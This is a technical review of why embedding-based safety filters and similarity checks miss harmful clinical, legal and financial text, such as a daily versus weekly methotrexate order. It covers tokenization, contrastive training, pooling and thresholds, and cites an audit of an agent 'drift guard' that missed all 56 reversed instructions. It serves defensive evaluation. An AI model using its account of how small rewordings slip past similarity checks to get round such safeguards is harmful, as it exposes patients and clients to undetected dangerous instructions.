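The ExpGuard team has released its prompts and labels, so one could use them to fit the same classifier to general-purpose and domain-trained embeddings and compare recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. But the collection may be too easy for embedding filters in one respect. To avoid duplicates, Choi and colleagues deleted prompts whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which removed 17% of the healthcare prompts left after the vote on labels. If the collection had included a daily and a weekly version of the same methotrexate order, this step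 could well have deleted one of them.

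## Why general training can blur specialist distinctions

A general-purpose embedding model could place the daily and weekly methotrexate orders very close together for five plausible reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. More medical text should help if "methotrexate" was rare in the model's training text, but more text of the same sort would not help if nothing in the training depended on telling "daily" from "weekly". The evidence for these causes is uneven, and most of it comes from search or single-word tests rather than safety filters.

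### Rare terms and word pieces

An embedding model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, built from the most frequent words and fragments in a large text collection. The tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, keeps a common word whole as one token and splits a rare word into several. *MedEIR* (2025), a project to build a medical embedding model, reports that a general tokenizer from the company Jina splits "ibuprofen" into ib-up-ro-fen and "prednisone" into pre-d-nis-one. None of these pieces suggests a drug, so the model has to learn the meaning from the whole sequence, and it has few chances to do so if the drug's name is rare in its training text.

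Texts that split into more pieces tend to get worse embeddings. Across languages, *ALEE* (2026) found correlations of −0.52, −0.79 and −0.71 on three test sets between the typical number of pieces and embedding performance. But languages that split into more pieces may also have complex grammar or an unusual script, which could explain the worse performance, and the comparison includes no professional vocabulary.

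Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, tested whether models do worse when medical words are split in the wrong places. Many medical terms combine Greek or Latin parts, such as "nephro" (kidney) and "pathy" (disease), but BERT, a widely used general language model, splits "nephropathy" into "ne-ph-rop-athy". Its tokenizer, the component that splits words, scored 16.2 out of 100 at finding the meaningful parts of medical words. The tokenizer of PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical papers, scored 19.2, and the researchers built one that scored 48.5. They then trained two models on the same four billion words of biomedical text, one with PubMedBERT's tokenizer and one with their own. The two models did almost equally well at finding medical terms in a text and matching them to database entries.

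Bad splits therefore seem to do little harm when a model is trained on enough medical text. Both models were, so the experiment doesn't test how well a general model handles terms that are both rare and badly split. Rarity is probably the more serious problem. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a project on training medical encoders, found that medical terms were sparse in most documents in all three collections it measured.

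Neither problem explains a missed methotrexate error, because the two orders differ only in the words "day" and "week", which are among the most common in English. Rare vocabulary better explains why a filter misses "upcoding".

### Everyday and professional senses

Most haircuts involve scissors and most motions are movements, but a banker and a lawyer use these words differently. "Discharge" is ambiguous even within medicine, where it can mean release from hospital or fluid from a wound. Older word embeddings handled this badly because they gave each word one fixed list of numbers. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes such a list as roughly an average over the word's senses, weighted by how often each occurs. For "haircut" that would be:

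v(haircut) ≈ p₁ v(hair) + p₂ v(finance)

If 98% of the haircuts in the training text involved hair, p₁ would be 0.98 and the financial sense would nearly vanish.

Current embedding models compute a word's embedding from its context, so "haircut" gets a different embedding beside "collateral" than beside "scissors". This distinguishes senses quite well even without specialist training. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) tested models on "Planck", a name shared by a physicist, a physical constant and a space telescope. It averaged the embeddings of labelled examples of each sense, then assigned each new occurrence to the closest average. General BERT was the weakest model, but its F1 never fell below 0.92. A model trained on astronomy papers stayed above 0.97 on one of the two text collections.

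*Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) collected ten contexts for each sense of words such as "Java" (the programming language or the coffee) and compared the embeddings. Similarities were high whether or not the senses matched, which the paper interprets as a sign that models struggle to tell them apart. That conclusion is shaky because some language models give almost any two texts a high similarity. The relevant measure is how much higher the similarity is when the senses match than when they differ.

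A word's everyday sense is therefore a weak explanation for most missed harm, at least when the text gives some context. A short prompt such as "How do we hide the haircut?" gives very little context, and neither test covered whole-sentence embeddings of such prompts.

### Contrastive training and shared topic

Contrastive training needs millions of paired texts, and developers collect most of them cheaply from the web, often by pairing a title with its article or a question with its answer. The other texts in the training batch serve as negatives, which the model must distinguish from the correct match. A title usually identifies the topic of its article and little else, so a model can do well at this task by learning to recognise topics.

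The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For one text it is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the text and its match, each sᵢ⁻ is the text's similarity to a negative, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a small number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is near zero when the text is much more similar to its match than to any negative.

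Suppose τ is 0.05, the match has a similarity of 0.9, and the only negative is an unrelated text at 0.3. Dividing the similarities by τ gives 18 and 6, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹²), or about 0.000006, and the model has almost nothing to learn from this example. If the negative is instead a hard negative, one that looks much like the right match, at 0.8, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127.

The same contrast appears in the gradient, which determines how far training moves each embedding. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gradient for a negative is proportional to its share of the sum in the denominator. That share is 0.12 for the hard negative and 0.000006 for the unrelated text, so the hard negative's gradient is about 19,000 times as large. Larger batches don't make up for this, because a thousand unrelated texts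 at 0.3 would produce a total loss of about 0.006, a twentieth of the loss from the single hard negative.

A batch of web text might contain one article about arthritis drugs and others about football and tax. The model can pick out the right article by topic alone, so the loss is close to zero whether or not the embedding records how often patients take the drug. Training does little to separate two texts when the negatives never include that kind of difference. To push the two methotrexate orders apart, the developers would have to include one as a negative for the other, and they would have to do the same for an instruction and its reversal.

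Robinson and colleagues proved a general version of this point. Under idealised assumptions, including unlimited negatives and independent features, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not it records a given feature of its input. Training on this objective can therefore produce a model that ignores the dosing interval, but won't necessarily do so.

The experiments used images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Across 33 encoders, a lower loss went with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture, apparently because colour was an easy shortcut. Harder negatives or a lower temperature reversed this, improving recognition of shape and texture but worsening recognition of colour. A second proof explains the trade-off by showing that an encoder that minimises the loss ignores any feature shared by the match and all the negatives. Training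 only on pairs of methotrexate orders would therefore not teach a model to record the name of the drug. Hard negatives are a promising remedy for dosing errors, but developers would need to mix them with ordinary negatives.

For text, the best evidence that embeddings favour topic comes from a study of scientific papers. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) used citations to sort 3.58 million papers into sub-fields, and then into narrower groups of papers on the same question. One sub-field, for example, covered a type of star, and its narrower groups separated ultraviolet from X-ray studies. Yoo then found each paper's ten nearest neighbours under four embedding models. With Google's Gemini model, 52.4% of the neighbours came from the paper's own sub-field, but only 21.0% came from its narrower group. In biomedicine the figures were 31.8% and 11.5%.

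Some of this shortfall comes from Yoo's test setup. Narrow groups with more than one paper averaged 19 papers, and Yoo searched a pool containing fewer than half of all the papers. Many papers therefore had fewer than ten correct neighbours to find, and even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%. The drop is still large, and it appears in all four models and all eight scientific fields. It also fits the contrastive training explanation, though Yoo didn't vary the training. SPECTER2, a model trained contrastively on scientific citations, did worst of the four, so training on field-specific pairs doesn't guarantee finer distinctions.

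### Averaging over tokens

Many embedding models average the vectors for a text's tokens, a step known as mean pooling, so changing one decisive word hardly changes the result. Suppose an order has ten tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Replacing one token with an unrelated one leaves nine in common, so the cosine similarity of the two averages is 0.9. In a note of 100 tokens, it would be 0.99.

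Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived an exact formula for the same effect among sentences. If a text has k sentences, and its embedding is the average of theirs, then:

D = 1 − √(1 − P(k − 1)/k)

P is the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of pairs of sentences in a text, and D is the average distance from the whole text's embedding to those of its sentences. For ten sentences on nearly the same subject, with P = 0.1, D is about 0.05. For ten more varied sentences, with P = 0.4, D is 0.2. A hospital discharge summary covers history, test results and drugs, so its embedding may be some distance from that of a single dangerous line in it.

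In real models, each token's vector depends on the rest of the text, so a text's embedding isn't an average of separately computed sentence embeddings. Gao and colleagues therefore joined ten sentences at a time from scientific papers and embedded each result as one text with BGE-large. The relation still held, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between how varied the sentences were and how far they lay from the embedding of the whole text.

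*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about averaging token embeddings. It scores pairs of texts from 0 to 1 on how much averaging hides the difference between them. The score is high when the two averages are close together but the token embeddings are spread out very differently. On random pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT had a mean score of 0.396, while two contrastively trained models built on it, E5-base and GTE-base, had mean scores of 0.029 and 0.018. In such models the token embeddings of a text lie close together, so averaging them discards little. One exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger relative of the encoder in kNNGuard, which scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for the model it was built on.

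These results don't settle the methotrexate case, because random Wikipedia texts differ in far more than one word. If the tokens of an order all lie close together before averaging, the earlier layers have either spread the effect of "daily" across the other tokens or largely removed it. Hara and colleagues did not measure which of these happens. Averaging is a clear danger for long, mixed documents, though a filter can reduce the danger by embedding each passage separately. For a one-line order, averaging is probably a smaller problem than contrastive training.

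### Crowded embeddings

Some models place all their embeddings in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, an early language model, random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). One of the 768 dimensions in its embeddings accounts for 41% of the variation and dominates every comparison.

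High similarity scores aren't harmful in themselves. If every pair scored 0.3 higher, an operator could raise the threshold by 0.3 and the filter would make the same decisions. Gao and colleagues found that the average distance between sentences was about 0.2 in E5-large, 0.6 in BGE-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet, though the three models perform comparably in practice. Crowding is harmful when the dominant directions have little to do with meaning, because pairs are then ranked in the wrong order.

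Parupudi tested 19 encoders and found that this problem mostly affects language models without training for similarity. On the nine crowded encoders, other ways of comparing embeddings beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels. On the ten well-spread encoders, which included most of the models developers use for search, the advantage was 0.001. A filter that uses a language model's own embeddings, as Fonseca and colleagues' did, is more exposed to this problem than one that uses BGE.

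Mikkelsen's *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (JMIR Medical Informatics, 2026) examined the same problem in clinical text. Mikkelsen tested 11 models in 13 configurations on three collections of 100 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and synthetic notes. GPT-4o wrote 200 queries for each collection, each with one correct document. Mikkelsen measured how crowded the document embeddings were and how well each model ranked the correct document. A model scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten.

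Mikkelsen then tried to correct the geometry without retraining, using whitening. This method subtracts the average document embedding and divides each direction by √(λ + ε), where λ is the variation along that direction and ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number near zero. This shrinks the dominant directions and stretches the weak ones. Mikkelsen calculated the correction from 80 documents and tested it on the other 20, rotating through the collection. The table shows seven of the configurations.

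| Model | Training text | Trained to match texts? | Average similarity between documents | Search score before | Search score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | general | no | 0.926 | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| BioBERT | medical | no | 0.958 | 0.396 | 0.592 |
| ClinicalBERT | medical | no | 0.930 | 0.229 | 0.436 |
| E5-Mistral | general | yes | 0.546 | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| BGE-base | general | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.872 | 0.826 |
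| MedCPT | medical | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| BioLORD | medical | yes | 0.300 | 0.798 | 0.777 |

Whitening restored only part of the lost search quality. Seven of the 13 configurations gained between 0.066 and 0.304, but none reached the 0.798 that BioLORD scored without whitening. The other six, all trained to match texts, lost between 0.021 and 0.051. E5-Mistral gained the most, although its document embeddings were less similar to one another than those of most models, so average similarity is a poor guide to which models need whitening.

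BERT-base and BGE-base share an architecture, but BGE-base also had contrastive training for search and scored more than three times as high. Training on medical text alone made much less difference. BioBERT, which has the same architecture, scored 0.396. Mikkelsen concludes that the training objective matters more than the training domain. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

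The whitening results depend heavily on ε because the embeddings had at least 768 dimensions, and 80 documents can show variation in fewer than 80 of them. Changing ε shifted some models' scores by as much as 0.75, and for several models it turned a gain into a loss or the reverse. The search task was easy. Keyword matching scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the three collections, matching or beating nearly every embedding model. A large hospital archive with thousands of near-identical notes would be a much harder test.

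Crowding is therefore unlikely to be why a filter such as Reflex-Guard, which uses a small model from the BGE family, misses harmful content. Whitening would also do little for a classifier-based filter, since logistic regression can already give a weak direction a large weight. No rescaling can separate the daily and weekly orders if their embeddings are identical.

### Unfamiliar field or harder texts?

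Models may be less accurate on specialist text simply because it is harder, rather than because of any of these causes. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, tried to separate the two explanations in finance. They built FinMTEB, a set of 64 financial datasets modelled on the standard general embedding benchmark, MTEB, and tested seven general-purpose models on both. Every model scored lower on FinMTEB, by 0.9 to 8.6 points out of 100 and by 4.4 on average.

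Financial texts also have longer and more complex sentences, so Tang and Yang measured difficulty in four ways: how often a small version of GPT-4o answered questions about the data wrongly, how many years of schooling a reader would need, how unpredictable the words were, and how far apart grammatically linked words were. They sorted the datasets into low, medium and high difficulty on each measure. The models still did worse on finance at every level, which Tang and Yang take as strong evidence that general models fail to capture specialist language.

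The evidence is weaker than that, because two datasets with equally readable text can still differ in the number of categories, the quality of the labels or the task itself. Tang and Yang also compared the benchmarks in a way that can exaggerate the difference. They fitted a line relating difficulty to performance for each benchmark and compared the two lines at zero difficulty, where the general benchmark's line was always higher. For two of the four measures, that line also falls more steeply, so the gap at zero overstates the gap for real texts.

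They also report that, task by task, a model's rank on MTEB does not correlate significantly with its rank on FinMTEB. With seven models, only a very strong correlation could have been significant. The models' rankings by overall average correlate fairly well across the two benchmarks (0.75), so a model that does well in general is still a reasonable first choice for finance.

A later paper, *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), tested 15 models, including Fin-E5, which Tang and Yang made by training E5-Mistral further on financial questions and answers. The negative examples in that training shared the financial subject but differed in intent. Fin-E5 averaged 0.677, compared with 0.648 for the original. It improved most at classification, from 0.645 to 0.757, but got worse at clustering and summarisation. Financial training helped E5-Mistral overall, but voyage-3-large, a commercial general-purpose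 model, also averaged 0.677 without that training.

A simple count of shared words outperformed every neural model at judging how similar two financial passages are, scoring 0.485 against 0.434 for Fin-E5 and 0.340 for BGE-large. Tang and Yang attribute this to the repeated standard phrasing in annual reports and the specialised terms. When two passages are nearly identical, a word count reflects exactly which words changed, but an embedding may lose the difference. The task used only two English datasets, but it is closer to the methotrexate problem than search is. On search, the word count did far worse than the modern embedding models.

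### What large models already know

Many recent embedding models are built from large language models whose training text includes much medicine and law. Tang and Yang raise this as a reason to doubt that specialist embedding models are necessary. It is a strong objection to the first two causes, because "upcoding" and the financial sense of "haircut" appear many times in a large model's training text, and the model has the capacity to interpret them in context. Broyde and Joshi's results are consistent with this, since their filter caught far more harmful medical requests with Google's cloud embeddings than with the small MiniLM encoder.

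The objection is much weaker against contrastive training. A language model may have learned that arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, but the embedding is a short summary of the model's internal activity, and the loss doesn't require that summary to include the dosing interval. In Yoo's comparison of two sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model, going from 0.6 billion to about 8 billion parameters raised the share of neighbours from the right narrow group by only 3 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that scale may help little here.

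Training on a wide range of text doesn't prevent dilution in a long document either, since the averaging formula applies whatever the model was trained on. It also doesn't prevent crowding. BioMistral, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on biomedical text, scored only 0.424 in Mikkelsen's search test, about half the score of the far smaller BGE-base. A hospital that switches to a larger general model can expect better recognition of technical terms. If it needs the model to distinguish daily from weekly orders, it would do better to ask the developer whether pairs like these were among the negatives used in training.

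## Similar wording is not the same meaning or the same risk

A high similarity score may reflect shared wording, shared meaning or shared risk, and a safety filter needs to detect shared risk. The three mostly occur together in everyday text, but often don't in clinical and legal text, where changing one word can make a safe instruction dangerous. The invented pairs below are examples.

| First text | Second text | Wording | Meaning | Risk |
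|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week | Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a day | close | different | different |
| Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week | The patient should have a single 10 mg methotrexate dose every seven days | distant | same | same |
| Upcode last month's visits | Tell the witness to forget the meeting | distant | different | similar (both are misconduct) |
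| A toxicologist asks which poisons a post-mortem can miss | A poisoner asks the same question | identical | same | different |

Shared wording is the easiest of the three to measure. A common measure is Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The weekly and daily orders share 7 of 9 words, an overlap of 0.78. The weekly order and its paraphrase share 4 of 17, an overlap of 0.24. If embedding similarity follows wording, the correct weekly order will be closer to the fatal daily order than to its own paraphrase. A filter that stores the daily order as a harmful example may also miss a reworded version of it.

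### One changed word

In medicine, replacing "withhold" with "administer" reverses an instruction, and writing milligrams instead of micrograms multiplies a dose by 1,000. In law, a tenant who "must" insure a building has a duty to do so, but one who "should" insure it may not. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), a project on radiology reports, notes that the training objectives of general encoders don't specify how much a mismatch in side of the body, severity or measurement matters clinically.

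*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which BGE-base rated the news headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as more similar to its own negation (0.96) than to another headline with the same meaning (0.88).

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test by altering sentences in five controlled ways. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and turns the graph back into a sentence. A second model then discards any result that does not clearly contradict the original. Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences, and each found a real change of meaning in at least 98%.

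The team then gave 29 embedding models an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered version. The table shows how often the models placed the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Adding a negation | 29% |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 21% |
| Dropping a detail | 10% |
| Replacing a word with a broader term | 9% |

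Wording had a large effect that these averages don't show. In one of the two test sets, the paraphrases kept nearly all of the original words, and 20 of the 29 models scored above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the other, the paraphrases kept far fewer of the original words, and the best model scored 0.80. MedEmbed-small, a medical embedding model, scored 0.60 on that harder set, lower than the general-purpose BGE-base at 0.69, but the sentences were not medical.

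Two studies of changed facts show an even sharper contrast. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took short passages from sources such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts and had a language model write two versions of each. One was a near-copy that changed a single fact, such as replacing "magnesium" with "beryllium". The other kept every fact but was wordier, about five times as long on average. A small general-purpose model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the accurate version in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

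*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) used sentences from real Wikipedia edits, most of which changed a number. Each sentence was reworded lightly by translating it into German and back, keeping all its numbers and names. BGE-base placed the reworded sentence closer to its source than to the edited version in 98.8% of cases. The two studies used different models, but they probably got opposite results mainly because they reworded sentences by different amounts. Changing a number shifts the embedding, but much less than a thorough rewrite does.

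That effect may also be too imprecise for clinical doses. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on invented financial sentences with differences such as 2% versus 20% growth. The models generally struggled to capture the numbers accurately.

### An audit of similarity checks

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited checks that software for AI agents uses to decide whether two texts agree. These checks compare a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold, as embedding-based harm filters do. One check, a "drift guard" in a system already in use, compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. Others accept an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.80, or discard a document as a duplicate at 0.95.

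People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's material, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test that compares only these two kinds of text can't show whether an embedding misses the reversal or just reflects the wording.

The audit avoids this with a 2×2 design that varies the decision and the wording separately. For an original instruction such as "Stop warfarin before surgery", the four kinds of comparison text might be:

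| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Stop warfarin prior to surgery | The patient must come off the blood thinner ahead of the operation |
| Opposite decision | Continue warfarin before surgery | There is no need to interrupt the blood thinner for the operation |

Frias built 10 such sets for each of two tasks, for a total of 80 pairs. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to tell whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Before running any encoder, Frias used a program to match the word overlap of the same-decision and opposite-decision texts. The audit covered nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

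When Frias compared only closely worded reversals with distantly worded restatements, the encoders scored far below chance. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal was closer to its original than any restatement was, and no higher than 0.04 in the other five. With all four cells, which paired close and distant wording with same and opposite decisions, the AUROC for telling same decisions from opposite ones at matched wording rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. Every configuration was better at telling close wording from distant wording, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

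When the wording was equally close, the two best encoders, a BGE model and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of about 0.90 on the first task and 0.79 to 0.82 on the second. This is good evidence that embeddings can represent negation to some degree, contrary to a common belief. The encoder in the drift guard was near chance, at 0.535 and 0.440.

### Why a threshold wastes the information

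Frias tested the nine configurations at five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, that existing software uses or vendors recommend. Frias scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on agreeing pairs and the accuracy on disagreeing pairs, so guessing scores 0.5. The median over 90 combinations was 0.525 and the best was 0.700.

Many of these thresholds were badly placed, but even a well-chosen one doesn't suit every pair. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by a median of 0.264, and the check doesn't identify which kind of pair it is scoring. Using a single threshold for both reduced balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

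The drift guard did worst of all, catching none of 56 changes to the meaning of an instruction. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer it. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9608, far above the 0.60 level below which the guard raises an alarm. All 56 changes scored at least 0.832.

Raising the threshold would not have fixed the guard, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, about the same range as the harmful changes. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test answers, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. The next table gives the guard's AUROC for each kind of change, where 0.5 is chance. An AUROC below 0.5 means the dangerous change usually moved the embedding less than a faithful rewrite did.

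| Change | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard was worst at weakened obligations and changed quantities, which matter most in contracts and prescriptions. It was closer to chance on negation, the change researchers have studied most. In these two sets, Frias did not match the harmful changes and the faithful rewrites for wording. In the first set, the harmful changes kept about twice as much of the original wording as the faithful rewrites did, which explains some of the low figures. But the same imbalance will probably occur in real use, because dangerous edits are often small.

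Frias also tried three repairs. Replacing the guard's encoder with mxbai gave chance-level results, even though mxbai had done well with matched wording. A classifier that used both cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap reached 0.750 on the first set but fell to 0.533 on the separately written one. A model that takes both texts together and judges whether one contradicts the other fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533. A hospital that tested either of the last two repairs only on its own developers' examples could easily have approved it.

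The audit is small, with only 10 pairs per cell, so the 95% confidence interval for the BGE model's AUROC of 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. A single annotator supplied the labels. One language model wrote all the texts, mostly short clinical and software instructions, including the "separately written" set, which came from a fresh session rather than another person. Frias tested only one complete system in use. The AUROC figures could therefore change a lot in a larger study. The 0 of 56 result is more reliable, because none of the changes came close to triggering the alarm.

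### Longer texts and clinical notes

A single changed word has less effect in a longer text. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, measured this by inserting either "not" or a harmless article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. Both edits add one word, but if a model represents meaning, adding "not" should change the embedding more. For each model, they plotted one curve of the similarities after adding "not" and another after adding an article. They then measured how much these "concept separation curves" overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

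The overlap was only 0.02 for a Dutch model on short descriptions of job skills. On Dutch web text, it rose from 0.09 for short sentences to 0.29 for sentences of all lengths. For LaBSE, a multilingual model, it rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on English web text. Inserting words at random often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the models may have reacted partly to the broken grammar.

Keuren and colleagues also report an overlap above 0.94 on every collection for a model from the MPNET family. Adding one word to some sentences almost reversed the direction of their embeddings. They conclude that the model reacts to the position of words rather than their meaning. A fault in the setup seems at least as likely, because another MPNET model did fairly well in Li and colleagues' Sentence Smith test.

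Results on whole clinical documents are more encouraging. *Clinical Note Comparison and Data Retrieval Via Embedding Vectors* (2026) describes a test of eight models on synthetic hospital discharge summaries in English, Finnish and Swedish. The researchers deleted, modified or paraphrased content, each at three levels of severity. On average, deletions and modifications moved the embedding further than paraphrases did. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ordered every case correctly, while multilingual-E5-large got 13.8% of them wrong.

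This result is the reverse of what Frias found with the drift guard, perhaps because the edits differed in size. A severe deletion presumably removes much more than one word. It is a good reason for a hospital to compare models before choosing one, but the result doesn't show that even the best model would detect a single wrong dose in a long summary.

### Safe and unsafe prompts

The studies so far test changes of meaning, which may not change the risk. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested risk more directly. They used 250 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as questions about the best way to gut a fish and to gut a human. They embedded each prompt with eleven encoders, most of them now superseded. An encoder separates safe from unsafe better when the similarity within a pair is lower.

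Some encoders give even unrelated prompts a high similarity, so the team rescaled the scores:

normalised similarity = (cosine − m) / (1 − m)

Here m is the encoder's average similarity for random pairs of prompts. After rescaling, a score of 0 means two prompts are no more similar than the average random pair, and 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. One encoder in the test has an m of 0.721, so a cosine of 0.86 becomes 0.50. Another has an m of 0.092, so the same cosine becomes 0.85.

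The table gives the average over all encoders for five of the ten kinds of pair.

| What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.36 |
| A word with two senses | 0.42 |
| The target of the action | 0.49 |
| Context | 0.59 |
| A question about historical fact or a biased one | 0.64 |

Context was hard for the encoders because it often adds only a few words. In one pair, the first question is about stealing a car and the second is about stealing a car in a video game. The professional context of a clinical question can be just as brief, such as a toxicologist's mention of a forensic report. The encoders had even more trouble with history, where one pair consists of a question about why Hitler attacked Poland and another about why he was right to do so. They were better at separating the two senses of a word, which fits the earlier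 finding that context usually distinguishes the senses of "haircut".

Kim and colleagues didn't match wording across the ten kinds of pair, so some of these differences may have the same cause as Frias's misleading first comparison. If the figurative pairs share fewer words than the history pairs, they will score lower even if the encoder understands them no better.

The team also tested whether texts with the same kind of risk lie close together. For each of 939 unsafe prompts, they found the ten nearest others and counted how many were in the same harm category. Requests for personal information and prompts with stereotypes grouped well. Disinformation grouped worst, probably because it ranges from false rumours to spam. Professional misconduct is just as varied, so a few stored examples of billing fraud are unlikely to catch an improper letter to another lawyer's client.

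Performance on general embedding tasks did not predict how well a model grouped the harm categories. Two encoders with leading scores on general tests did worse than a much smaller model from 2021.

### What a trained classifier can recover

Cosine similarity uses all the numbers in an embedding in a fixed way, so many small differences in topic and style can outweigh one important difference, but a trained classifier can give the important difference a large weight. Suppose a model embeds "withhold the drug" as (0.99, 0.14) and "administer the drug" as (0.99, −0.14). Their cosine similarity is 0.99 × 0.99 − 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.96, about the same as for Frias's pair. Logistic regression with weights (0, −20) and no constant gives "withhold the drug" a 0.06 probability of harm and "administer the drug" a 0.94 probability.

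This works only if the difference between "withhold" and "administer" lies in roughly the same direction in other texts, so that the classifier can learn it from examples. Two papers offer some evidence of this for negation. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) identifies 13 dimensions of BERT's embeddings that respond strongly to negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" shifts embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, though it tested encoders that match text with images.

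Cao provides the most direct evidence for sentence embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension. Cao used examples that each had a sentence t, a paraphrase p and a negated version n, and calculated how much dimension k helps on average to place the paraphrase closer:

v_k = average of (t_k p_k − t_k n_k)

The method then divides every v_k by the largest and gives each dimension a weight proportional to e^(a·v_k). The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour helpful dimensions, and a = 0 leaves the cosine ranking unchanged. The embedding model stays frozen.

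Cao tested eight general-purpose models on choosing the correct paraphrase from three candidates containing negations and opposites. They averaged 59% before their embeddings were reweighted, 74% with weights learned from 200 examples, and 75% with 1,000. Reweighting adds no information to the embeddings, so the information must already have been there. Weights learned from simpler negations raised the average on this test by only 2.4 points, so examples of one kind of change may not help much with another. Cao did not test doses or obligations.

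In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) made two embeddings of each sentence with Electra, an older language model, one by averaging its tokens and the other from a special marker. The two embeddings had a cosine similarity near zero, yet classifiers trained on either did about equally well on several kinds of linguistic task. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to the information an embedding contains.

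A classifier can perform much better than cosine similarity on the internal activity of chat models. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 30 characters a chat model was playing from its internal activity. Logistic regression reached an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.97 on three models, while a nearest-neighbour rule based on cosine similarity reached 0.56 to 0.77. The gap shrank from about 0.2 to less than 0.1 when the task was to classify the sentiment of single sentences. Those models are not sentence encoders, and a filter that screens short prompts may gain less from a classifier than these dialogue results suggest.

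Classifiers can also learn how their training examples were written instead of what they mean. Banerjee and Usbeck found this with two trained systems for finding passages that contradict a query. They replaced the trained part of each query with an average over all queries, which removed anything specific to that query. Their own system still kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain cosine similarity on the usual tests, because it had learned how a language model writes contradictions. A clinical filter could make the same mistake if one model wrote all the dangerous training examples and hospital staff wrote the safe ones.

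Even with good examples, logistic regression has trouble when risk depends on a combination of facts. Daily methotrexate is dangerous for arthritis and weekly is correct, but for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the usual daily dose taken only once a week would leave the patient undertreated. Suppose the embedding records the drug and the interval separately. The classifier's score is then the sum of a number for the drug (m or l) and a number for the interval (d for daily, w for weekly). To block both mistakes at a threshold t, it needs:

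m + d > t and l + w > t

To allow both correct orders, it needs:

m + w < t and l + d < t

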